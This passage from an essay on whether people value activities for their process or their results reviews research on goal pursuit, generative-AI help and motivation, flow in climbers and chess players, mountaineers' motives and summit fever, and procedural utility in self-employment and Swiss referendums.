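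A person's own goals can have a similar effect without any prize. Ayelet Fishbach and Jinhee Choi (2012), in *When Thinking About Goals Undermines Goal Pursuit*, asked some people at a gym to think about what they wanted to achieve by exercising, and others to think about the experience. Those who thought about their goals planned to spend longer on the treadmill but stopped sooner. Fishbach and Choi found the same pattern with origami, flossing and yoga. Their explanation is that people care most about results while planning, and most about the experience once they have started.

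This is the best experimental evidence on the guidance test. The exercisers did want to get fit, but keeping that goal in mind made it harder to act on, much as Sidgwick thought that aiming at pleasure makes it harder to get. The advice to "get fit" may help someone decide whether to join a gym but hinder them ten minutes into a run.

People can use generative AI to get the result of a task while doing less of the work themselves. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did short professional tasks, such as writing an email or suggesting ideas, either alone or with ChatGPT, and then did a different task. ChatGPT improved the work they did with it, but not the work they did alone afterwards. People who went from working with the AI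 to working alone felt more in control, but also more bored and less motivated.

The most likely explanation is contrast, much as a walk to the shops seems longer to someone who drove there yesterday. These participants were also doing office tasks for pay and probably already cared mostly about the result. The researchers measured reported feelings, whereas Lepper observed what children did when nobody asked anything of them. An experiment could test whether such help damages a goal valued for its process by recruiting people who write stories for fun, having a model write half of each story for some of them, and checking who is still writing a month later.

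### From what people want to what is good

Even perfect versions of these experiments would show only what people value and how they react. If nine people in ten want a real life for Boris, it doesn't follow that a real life is better for him. Most people want to be rich, but that doesn't mean someone who doesn't care about money is making a mistake. The stronger argument is that so many people value reality, and the best explanation is that it is valuable. That argument gets weaker whenever a survey reveals another explanation, such as status quo bias or concern for a worried girlfriend.

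Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people who refuse the experience machine may have learnt to value reality because doing so usually brings pleasure. Even if they did, they may now value it for its own sake.

Facts about what people want bear directly on whether their goals can be restated. It would be inaccurate to describe the principals in Bartling's experiment as wanting only money, even if paying for control is not sensible. But these facts are mostly averages, and each goal to be restated belongs to one person. Thirteen of the 79 students who read Nozick's scenario said they would enter the machine. If a life goes well when people get what they want, the machine might be good for those thirteen, whatever the other 66 answered.

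## What climbers and workers report

The people in those experiments mostly did tasks the researcher had chosen. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi instead asked people who had already put a great deal of time into an activity what they liked about it. He published the interviews in *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety* (1975).

After some trial conversations, he and his graduate students gave a standard interview and questionnaire to about 175 people: 30 rock climbers, 30 basketball players, 30 modern dancers, 55 chess players and 30 composers. A student who knew the activity interviewed each group. They also talked to surgeons. University of Chicago Magazine lists the four activities the book studies as surgery, chess, rock climbing and dancing to rock music.

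Csikszentmihalyi asked people to rank eight possible reasons for enjoying their activity. Over the whole sample, enjoying the experience and using one's skills came first, and prestige came last. The top answer combines the activity with the enjoyment of it, so we can't tell from it whether a climber would accept the enjoyment without the climb. People may have ranked prestige too low because they don't like to admit wanting admiration.

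Csikszentmihalyi called the state these people described "flow". Someone in flow is so involved in what she is doing that one action leads to the next without any thought about herself. A science professor who climbs said that on a route he can remember only the last thirty seconds and think ahead only five minutes. A chess player said the roof could fall in and, if it missed you, you wouldn't notice. Csikszentmihalyi thinks flow requires a clear task within the person's ability, which is why it is so common in games.

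People in flow often have their minds on a result. A high-school basketball player said that all he thinks about on court is winning. Csikszentmihalyi says that flow ideally involves no thought of results, and that a swordsman concerned about winning will lose to one who isn't. But looking for a winning move is different from worrying about what will happen if you lose, and Nguyen's striving player only needs to look for the move. Surgeons also get absorbed in operations, even though the patient's recovery matters most. So someone's absorption in an activity doesn't show that she values the process more than the result.

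People in flow can't report it at the time, because a question like "Am I doing well?" is enough to end it, so the interviews record what people remembered. In later studies, participants carried pagers that went off at random times of day, and they filled in a form about their experience after each signal. Csikszentmihalyi reasoned that if one response in ten described something like flow, the person probably spent a tenth of her life that way (quoted in Claremont Graduate University, 2000). This method relies much less on memory, but it measures how people feel and not why they are doing what they do, so a surgeon and a gambler could give the same answers.

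Csikszentmihalyi also chose people who had stuck with their activity, so his sample left out anyone who tried climbing once and hated it. That doesn't matter much for his aim, which was to find out what enjoyment is like, but it means the rankings can't show how most people feel about climbing.

### The misery of high mountains

The economist George Loewenstein, a former climber, doubts that enjoyment explains why people climb high mountains. For *Because It Is There* (1999), he read mountaineers' accounts of their expeditions, which mostly described misery from cold, hunger, exhaustion and altitude sickness. Many of their companions died. He was arguing against economists who treat utility as something people get from consuming things, because that view makes it hard to explain why anyone pays to spend weeks like that.

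When Loewenstein presented the paper at a conference on extreme sports, a French skier who had climbed Everest and skied down it told him that the experience was wonderful, like making love. Loewenstein didn't doubt that the man spoke from experience, but he wasn't persuaded. It was reasonable to distrust one enthusiast's account, but he should be just as careful about generalising from the accounts of miserable climbers.

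He and Csikszentmihalyi may both be right, because they were looking at different kinds of climbing. On warm rock, every move is a new problem. At 7,000 metres, a climber may do nothing for hours except breathe and lift one foot after the other, with little to become absorbed in. Even there, a climber who takes no pleasure in the process could still value it, just as a man who sits with a dying friend may find every hour painful and still want to be the one sitting there.

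Loewenstein's own explanation relies mainly on four motives, which Cole (2013) summarises in *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations*: self-signalling, mastery, meaning and goal completion. Self-signalling means acting to convince yourself that you have qualities you want. Joining a gym can make someone feel like a healthy person, but the feeling soon fades if she never goes. Climbing a high mountain provides better evidence because the climb is practically impossible to fake. A climber with this motive wants the result of a test, but that result is a fact about what she did, so reaching the summit by helicopter would not satisfy her. If this were her only motive, we would expect her to stop climbing once she was sure she had those qualities, but many people climb all their lives.

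Mastery, the pleasure of doing something well and being in control, is the motive closest to the ones Csikszentmihalyi's climbers gave. Loewenstein points out that mountaineers seem untroubled by dangers they think they can influence but fear those they can't, such as falling rocks. A more recent study supports him. According to Walton College's *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains*, the climbers got their satisfaction mainly from preparing well and managing risk, not from reaching the summit. Christopher Newman, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) that people facing the same danger hold strongly to one another's values, including disciplined preparation. But if he is right, a climber who tells an interviewer that preparation matters more than the summit may be repeating what climbers are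 supposed to think.

Loewenstein uses "meaning" to refer to a new perspective on life. After a narrow escape, mountaineers almost always wanted to give more time to the people close to them and less to their careers. This change lasts, and a narrow escape on a motorway might produce it just as well. It better explains why people are glad to have gone than why they set out, since few of them plan to have a narrow escape.

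### The last stretch

Of climbers' motives, the desire to complete a goal is the hardest to reconcile with the view that they value the process. People hate to abandon a goal they have set, and mountaineers with "summit fever" climb past their agreed turnaround time even when they know it could kill them. In a passage quoted by Sun Valley Magazine (2019), Loewenstein writes that the goal of reaching the summit "becomes detached from rational calculations" about its downsides.

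Loewenstein has done this himself. In APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs*, he recalls a 1986 holiday in the Canadian Rockies when bad weather had kept him and his wife Donna off one climb after another. At four in the morning, in a hut below the summit of Mount Assiniboine, the other climbers saw the weather and went down. Loewenstein was so frustrated that he insisted on going up. They climbed the ridge in a white-out, and he says he almost killed her. It isn't clear what frustrated him. He might have wanted to reach a summit, or just to do some climbing before he went home.

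The end of a climb is better evidence, because by then the climber has already done most of the climbing. Suppose a ridge has ten equal sections, and climbing each is worth 1 to her. She has finished nine when a storm comes in, and the extra danger of going on is as bad for her as losing 4. If she cares only about the process, she should turn round, since the last section would add only 1. If she weighs this correctly and still goes on, being on the summit must be worth at least 3 more to her.

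But people with summit fever often weigh things up badly. bergundsteigen, an alpine safety magazine, describes accidents that happen through a series of small decisions, each reasonable, which together commit people to more than they can justify. Thin air also affects judgement. So a climber's choice just below the top may be poor evidence of what she values. Her agreement in the hut to turn back at two o'clock is better evidence, and it suggests she cares more about getting home than about the summit. She presumably agreed because she expected to think differently at two.

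Summit fever is also a problem for Nguyen's account of striving play, because some climbers apparently can't give up the goal when they most need to. This doesn't show that they valued the summit all along, because people can feel driven towards something that turns out to be worth little to them. The mountaineer Jake Norton, for example, found climbing Mount Rainier at age twelve a painful slog. He kept his mind on the relief he expected at the top, but when he got there, he didn't feel what he had hoped to.

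### Memory and mountain books

Other climbers have the opposite experience and remember a miserable climb fondly. Loewenstein noticed that mountaineers' memories of an expedition could change almost as soon as they got past a hard stage or reached the summit. Some admitted that they misremembered their climbs, but they went back anyway. Such memories tend to depend on the best or worst moment and the ending, and very little on how long the experience lasted, so a climber can remember a mostly miserable expedition fondly if it ended well.

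Hart (2019), in *Exploring Cognitive Dissonance on a Ski Mountaineering Traverse*, describes noticing herself do something similar on Ishinca, a 5,530-metre mountain in Peru. She was unhappy on the way up and wasn't sure why she was carrying on. She distracted herself, told herself that the discomfort was trivial, justified what she was doing, and eventually changed her attitude to it. Someone who interviewed her only at the end would have missed most of this. Still, an attitude that began as an excuse can become sincere, and her later attitude would be the one to affect whether she goes again.

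People who write books about mountains also have to consider their readers. Loewenstein found that older books were full of comradeship, while newer ones described loneliness and even hatred between partners. He thinks recent writers are more honest. That may be true, but earlier writers may also have felt they should admire their companions, and later ones that they should be frank. The Himalayan Club's *The Unaccommodated*, an essay on mountain writing, argues that the best of this literature tries to keep people climbing, which makes the literature an unlikely source of neutral testimony about whether climbing is worthwhile.

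In *Because it's there — and all that*, Reynolds quotes conflicting explanations that climbers have given since 1789. Frank Smythe said that the charm of climbing lay in the emotions it provokes and not in the climbing itself, so he might have been tempted by Nozick's machine. A. F. Mummery loved being where nobody had been before, which no machine could give him. Gaston Rébuffat thought that climbing the Eiger would have been a lesser achievement in good weather. Reynolds observes that most mountains have a fairly safe and easy way up, but climbers look for the hardest. This preference, like the rules of climbing, shows that they want more than the summit, though Loewenstein's self-signalling explains it as well as a love of climbing does.

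### The price of a missed summit

Johnson (2015), in *High altitude mountain economics*, tried to estimate the monetary value of reaching the summit. He asked mountaineers to imagine that something beyond their control would stop them reaching it, and that a "benevolent banker" offered them the average cost of the trip as compensation. They could accept that amount or name a higher or lower one. He asked some people online and others on or near mountains in Oregon, Argentina and the Alps. The figures below are average answers as a percentage of the cost of the trip, with the number of people in brackets. On Mount Hood, he asked only about mountains of the same height as Aconcagua and Everest.

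| Where people answered | Missing the summit of Aconcagua | Missing the summit of Everest |
|---|---|---|
| Online, at low altitude | 166% (10) | 182% (6) |
| Mount Hood, Oregon | 48% (9) | 33% (3) |
| Aconcagua, Argentina | 87% (13) | 74% (4) |
| Near Mont Blanc | 71% (9) | 67% (7) |

Johnson concludes that people value these summits less when they are high on a mountain. That is a lot to conclude from 46 people, especially as he asked different people in each place. The online volunteers may have been keener on summits. Answers also differed widely between two groups at high altitude, whose averages for the summit of Mount Hood were 5% on Aconcagua and 163% near Mont Blanc. Johnson calculated his margins of error from the number of people who answered and the number who climb each mountain, not from how much the answers varied, so differences he calls statistically significant may not be.

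If the figures were reliable, the lower ones would mildly support the process view. Someone who thought a trip without the summit was a complete waste would presumably want at least her money back, and people on the mountains often asked for less. But the question didn't say how far they would get. One person may have imagined turning back just below the top, while another may have imagined three weeks in a tent at base camp, and so losing the climb as well as the summit. And a climber who accepts the full cost of the trip may plan to spend it on another attempt.

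A better survey would ask the same person how much she would pay for each of two trips, one that ends fifty metres below the summit and one that never leaves base camp. The difference between her answers would roughly measure how much the climbing was worth to her.

### Being your own boss, and having a vote

Economists have also asked how much process matters in working life and politics, where they can use much larger surveys. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) argue that people care about how results come about as well as the results themselves. They define procedural utility as the well-being people get from living under processes that support a positive sense of self by meeting their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others.

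One of their examples is self-employment. Frey and Benz used surveys that followed the same people in Britain, Germany and Switzerland over several years. Self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees, even those with similar pay and hours. Employees of small firms were also more satisfied than employees of large ones. Frey and his colleagues think this is because people dislike taking orders.

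The explanation is plausible, but pay and hours are only part of what people get from a job. The three economists admit that nobody can hold the results perfectly constant, because surveys don't record everything that differs between self-employment and working for someone else. A self-employed joiner may have more interesting work or a shorter journey, or may be able to turn away customers he can't stand. Selection is also a problem, as it was with Csikszentmihalyi's climbers, because people who hate running a business tend to give it up and get a job. The experiment on decision rights avoided these difficulties, but nobody can repeat it with whole careers.

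The study of political participation uses a cleverer comparison. Swiss cantons differ in how easily citizens can call and vote on referendums. Foreigners who live in a canton are subject to its laws but can't vote on them. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, and in earlier work based on more than 6,000 interviews, therefore compared citizens with foreigners. If better laws benefit both groups equally, but only citizens benefit from having a say, then

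citizens' gain − foreigners' gain = value of having a say.

Citizens and foreigners were both more satisfied with their lives in cantons with more extensive rights, but the effect was about three times as large for citizens. The citizens' additional gain, about two-thirds of their total, would come from having a say.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the laws benefit citizens and foreigners equally. Citizens vote for what suits them. If they choose to spend money on village clubs that few foreigners join, they will gain more than foreigners from the result as well as from the vote, and the calculation will count the extra benefit as procedural. The researchers allowed for differences in income, employment and personal circumstances, but not for how well each law suited each person.

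Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of what people value. If officials secretly threw away a citizen's vote, he might be just as satisfied as if they had counted it. Frey and his colleagues consider the objection that procedural utility is just another outcome. They reply that economists could have counted transaction costs as ordinary costs, but found it useful to name them. This is a reasonable defence of the name, but they define a good process as one that contributes to people's well-being, and a person can want to vote or run her own workshop without expecting it to make her happier.

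Their best example is a 1993 study by Allan Lind and his colleagues of people whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration, and who could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. Those who got a larger share of what they had asked for were more likely to accept, but whether they thought the procedure had been fair mattered much more. They may have wanted a fair hearing for its own sake, or they may have taken it as a sign that the award was about right and that a trial would not get them any more. To find out which, we would need to find people who were sure that a trial would get them more, and see whether they still accepted the award because someone had listened to them.
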